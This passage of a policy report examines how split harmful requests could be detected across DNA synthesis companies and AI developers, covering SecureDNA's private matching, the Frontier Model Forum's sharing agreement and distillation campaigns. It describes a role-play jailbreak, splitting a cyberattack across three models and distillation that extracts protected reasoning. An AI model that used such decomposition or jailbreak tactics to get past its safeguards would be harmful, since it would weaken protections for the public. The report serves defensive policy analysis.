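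Several IGSC companies later told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself, and they had no way to detect an order split among companies. Some added that if they demanded authorisation, customers would move to less cautious competitors. The researchers placed another round of orders with eight American companies outside the IGSC, several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to those companies about the first round. This time the researchers did not disguise the influenza fragments, and all eight companies shipped them.

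The IGSC called the study misleading when the results came out in 2024. According to Epstein and colleagues, it replied that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT, and that IGSC members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. A company that recognises a piece of influenza, sees that the buyer belongs to a leading research university and ships the order may have followed the protocol exactly. The companies might have responded differently to a buyer they didn't know.

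Edison and colleagues describe a much less reassuring customer, who ordered under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the address and contact details of a nonprofit that had an office but no laboratory. This description is hard to reconcile fully with the IGSC's account. Some companies may have traced the nonprofit to MIT, but that connection would not show that anyone at the university had approved the work. The guidance advised companies to check with the institution's biosafety officer, but only one company asked for evidence of approval. The IGSC's reply also does not apply to the 24 companies outside the IGSC that shipped.

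The test does not show that separate screening cannot work. It measured voluntary screening as companies practised it, and about two-thirds of those companies had never joined the IGSC. For most of them, it also could not establish whether they had missed the sequences or had noticed them and shipped anyway.

The companies that did recognise the fragments each found a controlled sequence in their own part of the order, without needing a competitor's records. If every company had done the same and refused to ship without a biosafety officer's confirmation, separate screening would have defeated the split order. But several of these companies said they could not ask for authorisation without losing business. EBRC describes the same pressure, since every extra check reduces the profit on an order and may annoy the customer. A legal duty on all companies to make these checks would relieve that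 pressure without requiring them to share records.

Some evidence from France suggests that law has this effect. France regulates certain fragments of dangerous agents. Edison and colleagues report that after the rule received publicity in 2024, many more of the companies serving French researchers began to use screening tools, having earlier turned down even free ones. This is one episode, and the people reporting it want fragments regulated more widely. Esvelt also founded the organisation behind SecureDNA, a free screening system that their article recommends. Still, the episode fits what the IGSC companies said about their competitors.

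The case for separate screening depends heavily on DNA fragments being recognisable. A company can identify a fragment of influenza as influenza, so it can judge an order without knowing where the rest is. The argument weakens as the fragments become too small to recognise, and a subtask given to an AI may not be recognisable as harmful at all. Three AI developers could apply identical filters perfectly and still each answer one harmless-looking part of a harmful task. Common checks on customers would carry over better to AI, because they depend on who is asking. But asking everyone who wants help with a spreadsheet for credentials is a much greater imposition than asking the few people who order genes from dangerous viruses.

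### From voluntary guidance to a bill in Congress

US policy has moved towards making common standards compulsory, though so far it has not got there.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | S.3741 (2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal research funding | Legal duty, with civil penalties |
| Whom it covers | Sellers of double-stranded DNA | Sellers of DNA and RNA, equipment makers and users | Suppliers of federally funded researchers | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, in the United States |
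| How anyone would check | No formal check | No formal check | Companies declare that they comply | Audits and unannounced tests |

HHS's 2010 guidance resembled the IGSC's protocol, and a 2015 review found that companies widely complied with it. In 2023, HHS lowered the length of the shortest sequence that screening should be able to detect from 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) to 50.

The 2024 framework was the first to tie federal funding to screening. From April 26, 2025, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they followed the framework. From 2026, these companies would also have had to look for short pieces, ordered in bulk or across multiple orders, that could be joined into something dangerous. Each company could have done this using only its own records, so the framework would not have addressed orders split among companies.

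The framework hardly had time to take effect before President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025. He issued a new order on biological research in May. According to Epstein and colleagues, the May order rescinded the framework and called for a replacement by August and a strategy by November for extending screening beyond federally funded research. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a commentary, describes the order more favourably, as an instruction to add enforcement to the framework. Neither the replacement nor the strategy had appeared by mid-June 2026.

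The delay has left researchers unsure which rules apply. Some told Epstein and colleagues that they thought the framework had replaced the 2023 guidance, which would leave nothing in force now that the framework is gone. Epstein and colleagues think the guidance probably still stands, because no one explicitly withdrew it.

A 2022 California law, AB 1963, requires California State University to write guidance on buying synthetic genes and asks the University of California to do the same. The University of California recommends buying from companies that meet the IGSC's criteria or offer equivalent protection, according to the Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*, so a protocol that competitors wrote for themselves is now a purchasing standard for a large public customer. Maryland considered a stricter bill in 2021, with compulsory certification and fines of up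 to $1,000 a day, but it was withdrawn before a vote. Opponents argued that screening needed federal rules rather than differing state laws.

Britain also relies on guidance. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets baseline expectations for companies and their customers. It says companies should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months. The EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would go further by legally requiring companies to screen orders and verify that customers are legitimate, but it was still under consideration in June 2026.

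National rules would leave gaps as long as buyers can order from abroad. Edison and colleagues did not test Chinese companies, which by one estimate have 40% of the world market. IFP, a think tank, argues that about 80% of companies would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. It thinks incomplete coverage can still deter people, provided they can't tell which companies screen. The framework's public declarations could weaken that deterrent, because anyone can use a list meant for honest researchers to see which companies are missing from it.

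The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), a bill in the US Senate, would address several of the weaknesses that the test exposed. It would give the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules on screening orders and verifying customers. The department would audit companies and send them test orders at random intervals, ending the IGSC's reliance on a single test at entry. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $750,000, and individuals up to $500,000. A company that demanded credentials for a fragment on the government's list would no longer have to fear losing the customer to an American competitor that didn't ask for them.

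The U.S. Congress bill would also go beyond separate screening through its central mechanism for detecting split orders, which the department could run itself or hand to an independent organisation. Companies would report to a central body, not to one another, and the customer information they submit would be exempt from public records requests. The bill would require companies to have "the ability" to submit information but does not say when they must do so. The department would presumably settle that in its rules.

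The bill's sponsors introduced it on January 29, 2026. In June, PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th) Legislative Design*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed it with the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Senator Cotton's office, the bill's supporters include Twist, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks. Their support makes commercial sense, because companies that already pay for screening would gain if their competitors had to pay for it too. They may not like every clause, but IDT, which helped found the IGSC and has screened orders separately since 2009, now backs a bill that would add a shared check for split orders to that screening.

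## The case for sharing threats but not customer records: AI developers and the Frontier Model Forum

The largest American AI developers tell one another about attacks on their models through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation whose members build the most capable AI models. As far as outsiders can see, they do not share their users' records. This puts them between banks, which can give a competitor a customer's name, and gene synthesis companies, which rarely do so and instead rely on each company applying the same checks.

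The argument for this approach is that developers gain most from learning about new methods of attack. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) that works by presenting a question the model should refuse as a scene in a play. Hundreds of people may be using the same trick, and it may well work on a competitor's model too. If the developer describes it to the competitor, engineers there can test it that afternoon and start blocking everyone who relies on it. Sharing one user's name would only let the competitor close one account, and the user could open another with a new email address.

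A description of the trick also reveals nothing about any customer. The developer sharing it hands over no conversations, accuses nobody and gives rivals no list of its clients. People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, so developers have good reason not to share conversations. But knowing about a trick does little to help them connect the parts of a request that someone has split among several developers.

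### What the six members agreed

The Frontier Model Forum has been responsible for setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks since its launch in July 2023. On March 28, 2025, it announced an information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member signed after the Forum spent a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, so a developer that finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it does not violate the agreement. The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It probably doesn't cover ordinary fraud, which makes up most of what American banks share.

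Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Membership* page now lists all six, but older descriptions, such as an old version of its home page, list only the founders. All six are parties to the agreement, according to the *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee on June 4. A company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and has a track record of safety, under the criteria in the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Many developers are therefore outside the Forum, including some whose models a determined person might use for part of a task.

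Members can share three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, or exploitable flaws. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data.

Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. The Forum's examples are potential threat actors, attack vectors (the routes attackers take) and cyber-threat indicators. In computer security, an indicator is usually a technical trace, such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

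The last category, capabilities of concern, includes models' abilities related to developing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously. If one developer finds that its new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into industrial control systems, it can warn the others to test theirs for the same ability.

The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security, including improving safeguards, testing models and building better systems for detecting misuse. None of them covers decisions about a particular customer's account, whereas section 314(b) allows banks to use shared information for such decisions. A developer could presumably still close an account that its improved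 detection system had flagged.

### What members have shared so far

According to the Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" biology and cybersecurity prompts, which either a researcher or an attacker might write.

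The work on dual-use prompts is the most relevant to decomposition, because breaking up a harmful task tends to produce dual-use questions. Better guidance might help a developer judge more accurately which of them to answer and for whom. But the developer still would not know from the guidance that the same person had taken the next question to a competitor.

In May the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and reported concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies. In June Meserole told Congress that the sharing mechanism had been established, and described it as a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats.

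All of this comes from the Forum, and none of the three accounts says how many warnings were sent or attacks stopped. FinCEN's figures for section 314(b) at least show how often banks use the provision, though they are a poor guide to how many criminals banks catch. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the number of warnings exchanged in a year would be much less useful to them. Without that number, outsiders can tell that members share something but not how often.

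### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it.

Banks share information, report suspicious activity and respond to it. When Northside asks Riverside about a customer, the banks are sharing information. When either files a SAR, it is reporting, and when it freezes a stolen payment, it is responding. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum handles only information sharing. The Forum wrote in slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US standards agency that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

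This separation is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum advises against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting duties, because companies would then limit what they share. Under Section 314(b), another bank's answer can create a duty to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). An AI developer under the Forum's agreement can ask about a strange pattern without taking on a reporting duty, unless another law makes the answer reportable.

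The Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit weaker signals that would not justify a formal report, such as near misses and anomalies. This seems to favour pooled detection, because the pieces of a split request are weak signals almost by definition. But the brief warns against "over-sharing", which overwhelms recipients with information of little value, and Meserole urged Congress to prioritise useful information over volume.

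These two pieces of advice are hard to follow together when the aim is to catch split requests. A harmless-looking subtask is useful to a recipient only when combined with the other subtasks, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. A channel that carries only information already known to be important will leave it out. The Forum's preference makes good sense for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is useful by itself to whoever receives it.

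### Whether a "threat actor" includes a user's account

The progress update lists "information about potential threat actors" among the things members may share. This could mean a description of a group, such as state-backed hackers who write their prompts in a certain way, or it could mean the email addresses, payment details and internet addresses behind particular accounts. The difference matters because only identifiers would let another developer look the person up.

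The agreement may allow identifiers. Its examples also include cyber-threat indicators, and an internet address is a standard one. The permitted uses include "threat actor profiling" and improving systems that detect unauthorised access, both of which would be difficult without any identifying details.

The Forum defines threats as attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. A hacker who uses a stolen login clearly fits this definition, but a paying customer who asks ordinary questions and plans to misuse the answers does not clearly fit it. Splitting a task might count as a vulnerability because it is a way around safeguards, so a developer could warn others about the method. It is much less clear whether the developer could also name the customer. Most of the items that the Forum reports its members have exchanged are technical material about attacks and defences.

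The Forum's announcement, update and brief do not mention account identifiers. The most natural reading is that members may share technical identifiers for people who attack their models, but have not said whether they do. The agreement does not prove that the six companies exchange lists of suspicious users, and it is not a basis for promising users that they never do.

### Which split requests could come to light

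The agreement can now be placed on the four levels of sharing.

| What a developer shares | Under the Forum's agreement | Use against a split request |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Clearly covered, and members have shared jailbreaks | Others may recognise a piece that uses the same disguise |
| Identity of a suspected actor | Probably covered for people who attack models; unclear for other users | Others can search their accounts for the same person |
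| Individual flagged event | Covered in part, since members can share the text of an attack | Others can search for the same text |
| Complete records | Outside the three categories | Could bring together pieces that nobody had flagged |

Suppose a man wants to break into a water company's network. He asks one developer's model how a common make of pump controller communicates, a second to write a short script that lists the devices on a network, and a third to polish an email to the company's engineers. Technicians make such requests every day, so no filter blocks them. None of the developers has found a vulnerability, an attacker or a new capability, so none has anything to send the others under the agreement.

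He would be easier to catch if he were impatient. Suppose he uses the trick with the play to get a more aggressive script, and the second developer notices and adds the wording to the members' collection of jailbreaks. If he has tried the same wording on the third developer's model, staff there can find it in their records and look at what else he asked. Each company has caught him from its own piece, without knowing about the other piece. Like separate screening of DNA, this works only for pieces that are recognisable by themselves.

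The first developer could connect him to the question about pump controllers only if the second also passed on something that identified him, such as his payment details. Somebody could then begin to see the whole task. But the search would start only if he made a mistake, as the bank customer did when he asked a teller about the reporting limit.

### Mass copying of models

Adversarial distillation is the best-documented AI activity that spans several developers. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do it legitimately, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when a competitor breaks the terms of service and sends a model enormous numbers of questions to copy its abilities.

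In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so the scale becomes obvious only when somebody links the accounts.

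Later disclosures involved larger numbers. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News. The operators also used stolen credit cards and access keys, and some of the laboratories secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. A developer that shared the flagged traffic in full could therefore also expose questions from people who did not know they were using Claude.

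Bloomberg reported on April 6, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect these campaigns. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the companies were doing so through the Forum. Distillation with fraudulent accounts fits the agreement quite well, since it involves unauthorised access.

Five months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said in a joint advisory that the companies behind the campaigns "deliberately distribute operations across multiple providers, platforms, and pathways", partly so that no single point of detection would catch them. The companies also used several developers so they could copy the best features of each model. When one route was blocked, some switched automatically to another.

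Sharing identifiers could help with this. Suppose an operator controls a thousand accounts at each of three developers and connects to all of them through one set of proxy servers, which hide where the traffic comes from. When the first developer blocks the accounts, the operator moves the work to the second. If the first has sent the proxies' internet addresses to the others, the second can recognise the traffic without reading anyone's conversations, at least at first.

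Each developer can also notice many signs of a campaign this size on its own. The three agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum use, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could generate. A harmful task split across providers, however, may consist of only three questions, asked by someone with a home internet connection and a genuine credit card. So even if sharing works well against distillation, it may not work against this kind of split, which is the main subject of this report.

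It is hard to establish how much the sharing has helped. Anthropic had identified 24,000 accounts more than a month before Bloomberg reported any cooperation. In October, Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). It called the evidence early and attributed the drop to methods for protecting Claude, so the estimate is better evidence for strong defences at one company than for sharing between companies.

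Another campaign began in the first week of July, three months after the reported cooperation started. Its operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing protected reasoning, the internal working a model does before it answers, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Other developers can test whether the manipulation works on their own models without knowing who was behind it, which is the main argument for sharing techniques.

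### Whether a commercial threat made sharing easier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and a cheap copy of any of their models would hurt the company that built the original. They may have found it easier to cooperate against copying than against a threat to the public.

Developers have more incentive to share information about distillation than about other misuse. The developer is the victim of distillation, so it can report a campaign without admitting that its model helped someone do harm. A company that told competitors how a user had obtained help with a weapon would be admitting that its safeguards had failed. The accounts used for distillation were also fraudulent, so few genuine customers would object to losing their privacy. Sharing had political support as well. On April 23, less than three weeks after Bloomberg's report, the White House accused China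 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, OpenAI and Anthropic sought cooperation on distillation despite well-known tensions between their chief executives, and the announcements supported the case for US controls on exporting AI chips to China. This suggests that the companies had something to gain from cooperating and from being seen to cooperate.

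The dates complicate this explanation. The members signed their agreement a year before Bloomberg's report and focused it on weapons and cyberattacks. They had exchanged jailbreaks and vulnerabilities by mid-February 2026, so concern for public safety or for their reputations was enough to make them share techniques. They may have needed a commercial threat before sharing anything closer to identities, but this is a guess, because nobody has published what the three companies told one another about distillation.

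The companies would also dispute that the threat is only commercial. Meserole argued in his testimony that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. If its makers release it openly, anyone can use it for an attack, and no developer can refuse the request. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, also treats the practice as a safety problem. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for the companies, because the agreement permits members to use shared information only for safety and security. Sharing information to protect revenue would be harder to defend, particularly given the uncertainty over antitrust law. Meserole asked the government to clarify what companies may share, and thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

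On balance, the commercial interest probably helped. Distillation was a commercial threat to all three competitors, and they had little to be embarrassed about. Neither reason to cooperate applies when a person quietly splits a dangerous task among them, so it is risky to assume that cooperation on distillation will extend to misuse by ordinary-looking customers.

### Direct referrals and newer bodies

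A developer could warn a competitor without the Forum by writing to the other company's security team. The closest thing to such a warning in the public record came before the agreement, when the Forum held trial briefings on lessons from members' publications. It used Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. In its progress update and brief, the Forum describes no case in which one developer referred a particular user to another.

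The US government has proposed a broader channel. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. An ISAC lets companies in one industry exchange warnings about security threats. Three government offices, including the Department of Homeland Security, were to set up the AI-ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

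Some of the organisations that would work alongside a new centre are unenthusiastic about it. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that companies should use the centres they already have. Meserole similarly told Congress in June that building on existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. Both have a stake in the answer because they run existing channels, but a new centre would have to earn companies' confidence from scratch.

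Developers can already report to the government voluntarily. CISA published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents in January 2025, and according to Meserole, many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the federal government. An agency that heard from several developers could in principle connect their reports, as the FBI could with suspicious DNA orders, but it would still depend on each developer noticing its own part of a split request.

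In September 2026, news emerged that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but the three companies planned to start without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body could require members to check their own users' histories for decomposition, much as the IGSC requires its members to screen orders, but that alone would not let one developer see what another's users are doing.

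The three agencies that described the distillation campaigns recommend that companies go further than the Forum's published examples and correlate activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one account. If a user sends every part of a split request through one aggregator, it may be the only business that sees them all. But the agencies found that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, so the developers may not be able to tell that the parts came from one person.

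## The case for matching records through an intermediary without disclosing them

When one institution asks another about a customer, it has to name the customer. If the customer is innocent, the institution has told a competitor something damaging about them without any benefit. AI developers mostly avoid this by sharing misuse techniques instead of names, but techniques do little to connect the parts of a request split across providers.

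Supporters of private matching think providers can avoid this choice. Private matching is a cryptographic comparison of two parties' records that reveals only the entries they share. Two banks could discover that they both suspect the same person and learn nothing about anyone else on each other's lists. Two providers can run the comparison between themselves, but forty would find it easier to use one intermediary. The intermediary must match the records without seeing them, because otherwise the providers would be disclosing them to a third party.

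### Why hashing a list does not hide it

The obvious way to compare lists without revealing them is to hash them. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same e-mail address always produces the same string, and nobody can calculate the address from the string. Northside could hash the addresses of the customers it suspects and send the strings to Riverside, which would hash its own list and look for matches.

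But an employee at Riverside can find matches without reversing the hashes. He can hash every address on a list, such as Riverside's customer file or one leaked from an online shop, and look for the results among Northside's strings. Each match gives him the e-mail address of somebody Northside suspects. An ordinary computer can test millions of addresses a second. Hashing protects only data that nobody can list in advance, and e-mail addresses are easy to list.

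Short pieces of DNA have the same weakness, because DNA has only four letters and a computer can run through the combinations. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) point out in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that mixing a secret key into the hash doesn't solve the problem. Both parties need the key to make their hashes comparable, so each can still test guesses against the other's list.

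### Private matching in small numbers

In private matching, each party has its own secret. Suppose Northside and Riverside agree on a public way to turn each customer's e-mail address into a number. They also agree to do all their arithmetic modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Northside chooses 3 as its secret exponent, and Riverside chooses 5.

Northside suspects one customer, whose address becomes the number 4. It raises 4 to its secret power, 3, gets 64, and subtracts 23 twice to get 18, which it sends to Riverside. Riverside raises 18 to its own secret power, 5, subtracts 23 repeatedly until 3 remains, and sends the 3 back.

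Riverside suspects the same customer and one other, whose address becomes 9. It raises both numbers to the power 5 and sends Northside the results, 12 and 8. Northside raises these to the power 3.

| Customer's number | Who holds it | After the holder's secret power | After the other bank's secret power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Northside | 4³ leaves 18 | 18⁵ leaves 3 |
| 4 | Riverside | 4⁵ leaves 12 | 12³ leaves 3 |
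| 9 | Riverside | 9⁵ leaves 8 | 8³ leaves 6 |

Northside now has a 3 from its own customer and a 3 and a 6 from Riverside's list. The two 3s show that both banks suspect the person behind the number 4. They match because raising a number to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power 5 and then 3. The 6 matches nothing, so Northside learns that Riverside suspects somebody else, but it would have to undo Riverside's exponent to find out who.

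With numbers this small, someone could find the exponent by hand in a minute by trying every possibility. Real systems use far larger numbers, often hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent from those.

Guessing remains possible in a weaker form. Northside could add a thousand invented suspects to its own list to see which of them Riverside also suspects. But each guess now has to pass through Riverside, which can limit how many entries it processes, whereas a thief with a copy of the hashed list can keep guessing alone indefinitely.

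### How SecureDNA checks an order without reading it

SecureDNA, the free screening system that Edison and colleagues recommend, applies this arithmetic to DNA orders. A Swiss foundation runs it, and its designers include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. The system must protect both the customer's sequence and the list of hazards. Anyone who knew exactly which sequences are on the list could try to design around them.

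When an order arrives, the gene synthesis company's software lists every overlapping window of 30 or 42 nucleotides in the sequence, along with short stretches of the protein it would encode. The hazard database holds windows from controlled sequences and from variants the designers predict would still work. It leaves out any window that also occurs in harmless sequences, so that an exact match is evidence of a hazard.

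The company must not send its windows to the database as they are, so it first goes to a keyserver, a computer that holds a secret key. Using the same small numbers, suppose a window becomes 4. The company disguises it with a random exponent, 3, and sends the keyserver the result, 18. The keyserver applies its key, 5, and returns 3. The company undoes its own exponent by raising the returned 3 to the power 4, which gives 81, or 12 modulo 23. The keyserver would have produced the same 12 from the original 4, but it received only 18. The company sends 12 to the database, which compares it with hazards transformed with the same key.

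| Who | What they learn |
|---|---|
| The company | The order, which it had already, and whether anything in it matched |
| Whoever runs the keyserver | Nothing about the sequence or the result |
| Whoever runs the database | The length of the order, perhaps that two companies' orders share a window, and which hazard windows matched |

A dishonest operator with the whole key could still hash an unlimited number of guesses. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among five keyservers, any three of which can process an order together. The shares change every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three servers between changes. The keyservers also limit how many windows a company can submit, which stops it from working out the hazard list by trial and error. After the check, the company receives a signed and dated certificate that it can show to a regulator.

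To measure false alarms, Baum and colleagues screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. Without proof of authorisation, the system would have refused 0.27% of them. Thirty refusals, or about one order in 5,000, were mistakes, all involving relatives of controlled viruses that were missing from the public reference collection. At current demand, the system would wrongly refuse about four orders a day worldwide, while correctly requiring about 50 customers a day to show authorisation. An earlier version of the article, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), reported no false alarms from the same quantity of DNA, but it did not count refusing a close relative of a dangerous virus as a mistake.

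### A record of fragments from every company

SecureDNA's main defence against split orders is to recognise very short fragments, as providers do when they screen separately. Baum and colleagues think this is not quite enough. They observe that a laboratory can join pieces of DNA, whereas counterfeiters can't convincingly tape together a banknote printed in pieces at several shops. To catch a split order, somebody therefore has to keep track of which fragments people have ordered from all companies and made on benchtop DNA printers.

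The database can do this without reading the orders. It stores the hashed windows of each hazard in their original sequence and logs which ones have been ordered and from which company. Suppose someone orders a fifth of a virus from each of five companies, and each company ships because its piece is harmless alone, as several did in the 38-company test. The log would show orders from five companies filling in the sequence of one virus. SecureDNA could then alert the companies or the police, and the companies could hold orders in progress and demand authorisation for the remaining pieces.

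The log needs to cover nearly every company, because if two of the five used another system, it would contain only three-fifths of the virus. Governments could each require a national log, but they would have to exchange the contents, which Baum and colleagues consider unlikely for diplomatic reasons. They suggest that a non-profit in a neutral country could avoid this problem because it would hold only hashes. The designers also refused government money to keep the project neutral.

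The log doesn't record customers. This protects their privacy, and a buyer can't avoid a match by using five names, but five laboratories studying the same virus look much like one buyer placing five orders. This could happen often for a much-studied virus such as influenza, because the log also includes orders from authorised laboratories. Someone would then have to ask the companies who their customers were, so private matching would only have delayed that disclosure.

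Baum and colleagues also suggest using the records to investigate an attack. The system could keep hashes of all orders and divide each retired key among trusted authorities, who would release it only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search years of old orders for the source, but nobody could read the orders before then.

### What outside analysts found in the code

A system can be badly built even if its cryptography is sound. In December 2025, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They examined how the system's parts communicate, not the cryptography itself, and worked largely from about 64,000 lines of source code because the written descriptions lacked enough detail.

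Their main finding was a flaw in the handshake that a company's computer and a SecureDNA server use to identify themselves. The designers meant it to let each side verify the other, but only the company could be sure whom it was talking to. Someone who controlled a corrupt keyserver could wait for an honest company to connect, then impersonate that company to an honest keyserver. The attacker could then send queries up to the company's limit and learn parts of the hazard list. The team built a working version of this attack.

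They also found that nothing firmly tied the database's answers to the questions. If a company had reconnected within the same secure session, an attacker could have swapped "denied" for "accepted". SecureDNA did not allow such reconnections, but a careless update could have made the attack possible.

Sherman and colleagues rated the risk from both weaknesses as low. The secrecy of customers' orders, which matters most to the companies, seemed to them "solidly protected". SecureDNA has since fixed the greeting in version 1.1.0 with about five lines of code, using a correction they had proposed and proved secure. That version also has an optional mode that could tie answers to questions, but they had not studied it.

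Sherman and colleagues were less comfortable with how much depends on monitoring. In the software they studied, companies set their own query limits. SecureDNA's staff said they rely on automatic alerts and human intervention to catch abuse, but the code for this is not public. The staff also said that keeping the hazard list secret was not very important, because most known hazards already appear in published documents. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and noted that a much simpler system would be enough if the list didn't need protecting.

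### Proposals for a shared order log

Two policy proposals would give a log of orders official backing. In *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, published by RAND in July 2024, Epstein, Webster and colleagues asked how companies or third parties could ensure that suspicious orders split across providers are detected. They recommended a database of order information, along with customer screening, reports to law enforcement and checks on companies' compliance. They designed these recommendations to implement the executive order behind the 2024 framework, which is no longer in force.

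ARI's July 2025 proposal (Weathers, 2025) is more specific about who could see which data. Every company that screens orders could consult the compiled list of dangerous genes, under strict conditions. Only federal agencies, or an outside body working for them, could see customer and order information from across the industry. The database would use cryptography to find patterns, so companies would not have to show customer data to competitors.

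Weathers wanted the government to assign this job to an agency by October 2026, and Congress to pay a contractor to keep the system running. ARI wrote the proposal for the overdue replacement of the 2024 framework.

Unlike SecureDNA's log, ARI's would contain customer profiles, so it could distinguish five unconnected laboratories from one person placing five orders under their own name. But a government office or its contractor would then hold a record of who is ordering what across an entire industry, which would be much more useful to a thief than a table of hashes.

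### Project Aurora's simulated launderers

Laundering usually shows up as a pattern of payments, so banks need more than a way to match entries. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested in *Project Aurora* (2023) whether banks could look for such patterns together while protecting the data. Researchers simulated payments between people, businesses and banks in several countries, planted laundering networks among them and measured how many of the launderers they could find under different arrangements.

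The researchers had hoped to encrypt everything with homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with data it cannot read, but the encrypted payments took up too much memory. They instead encrypted only the personal details, such as account identifiers, and added random noise to the payment data to obscure it. In some arrangements, banks or countries kept their records on their own systems and trained a detection model together, exchanging only the adjustments to the model.

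| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with fixed rules at separate banks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate banks using fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Separate banks using machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% fewer |
| Separate banks that train a model together | Slightly under 70% | 40% fewer |
| One protected pool in each country | About 60% | Similar to the cross-border pool |
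| National pools that train a model together | About 70% | More than 75% fewer |
| One protected pool across borders | About 75% | 80% fewer |

(The project's closing summary is less flattering to the two arrangements with jointly trained models. It puts them at about twice the rate of fixed rules, which would be nearer 50%.)

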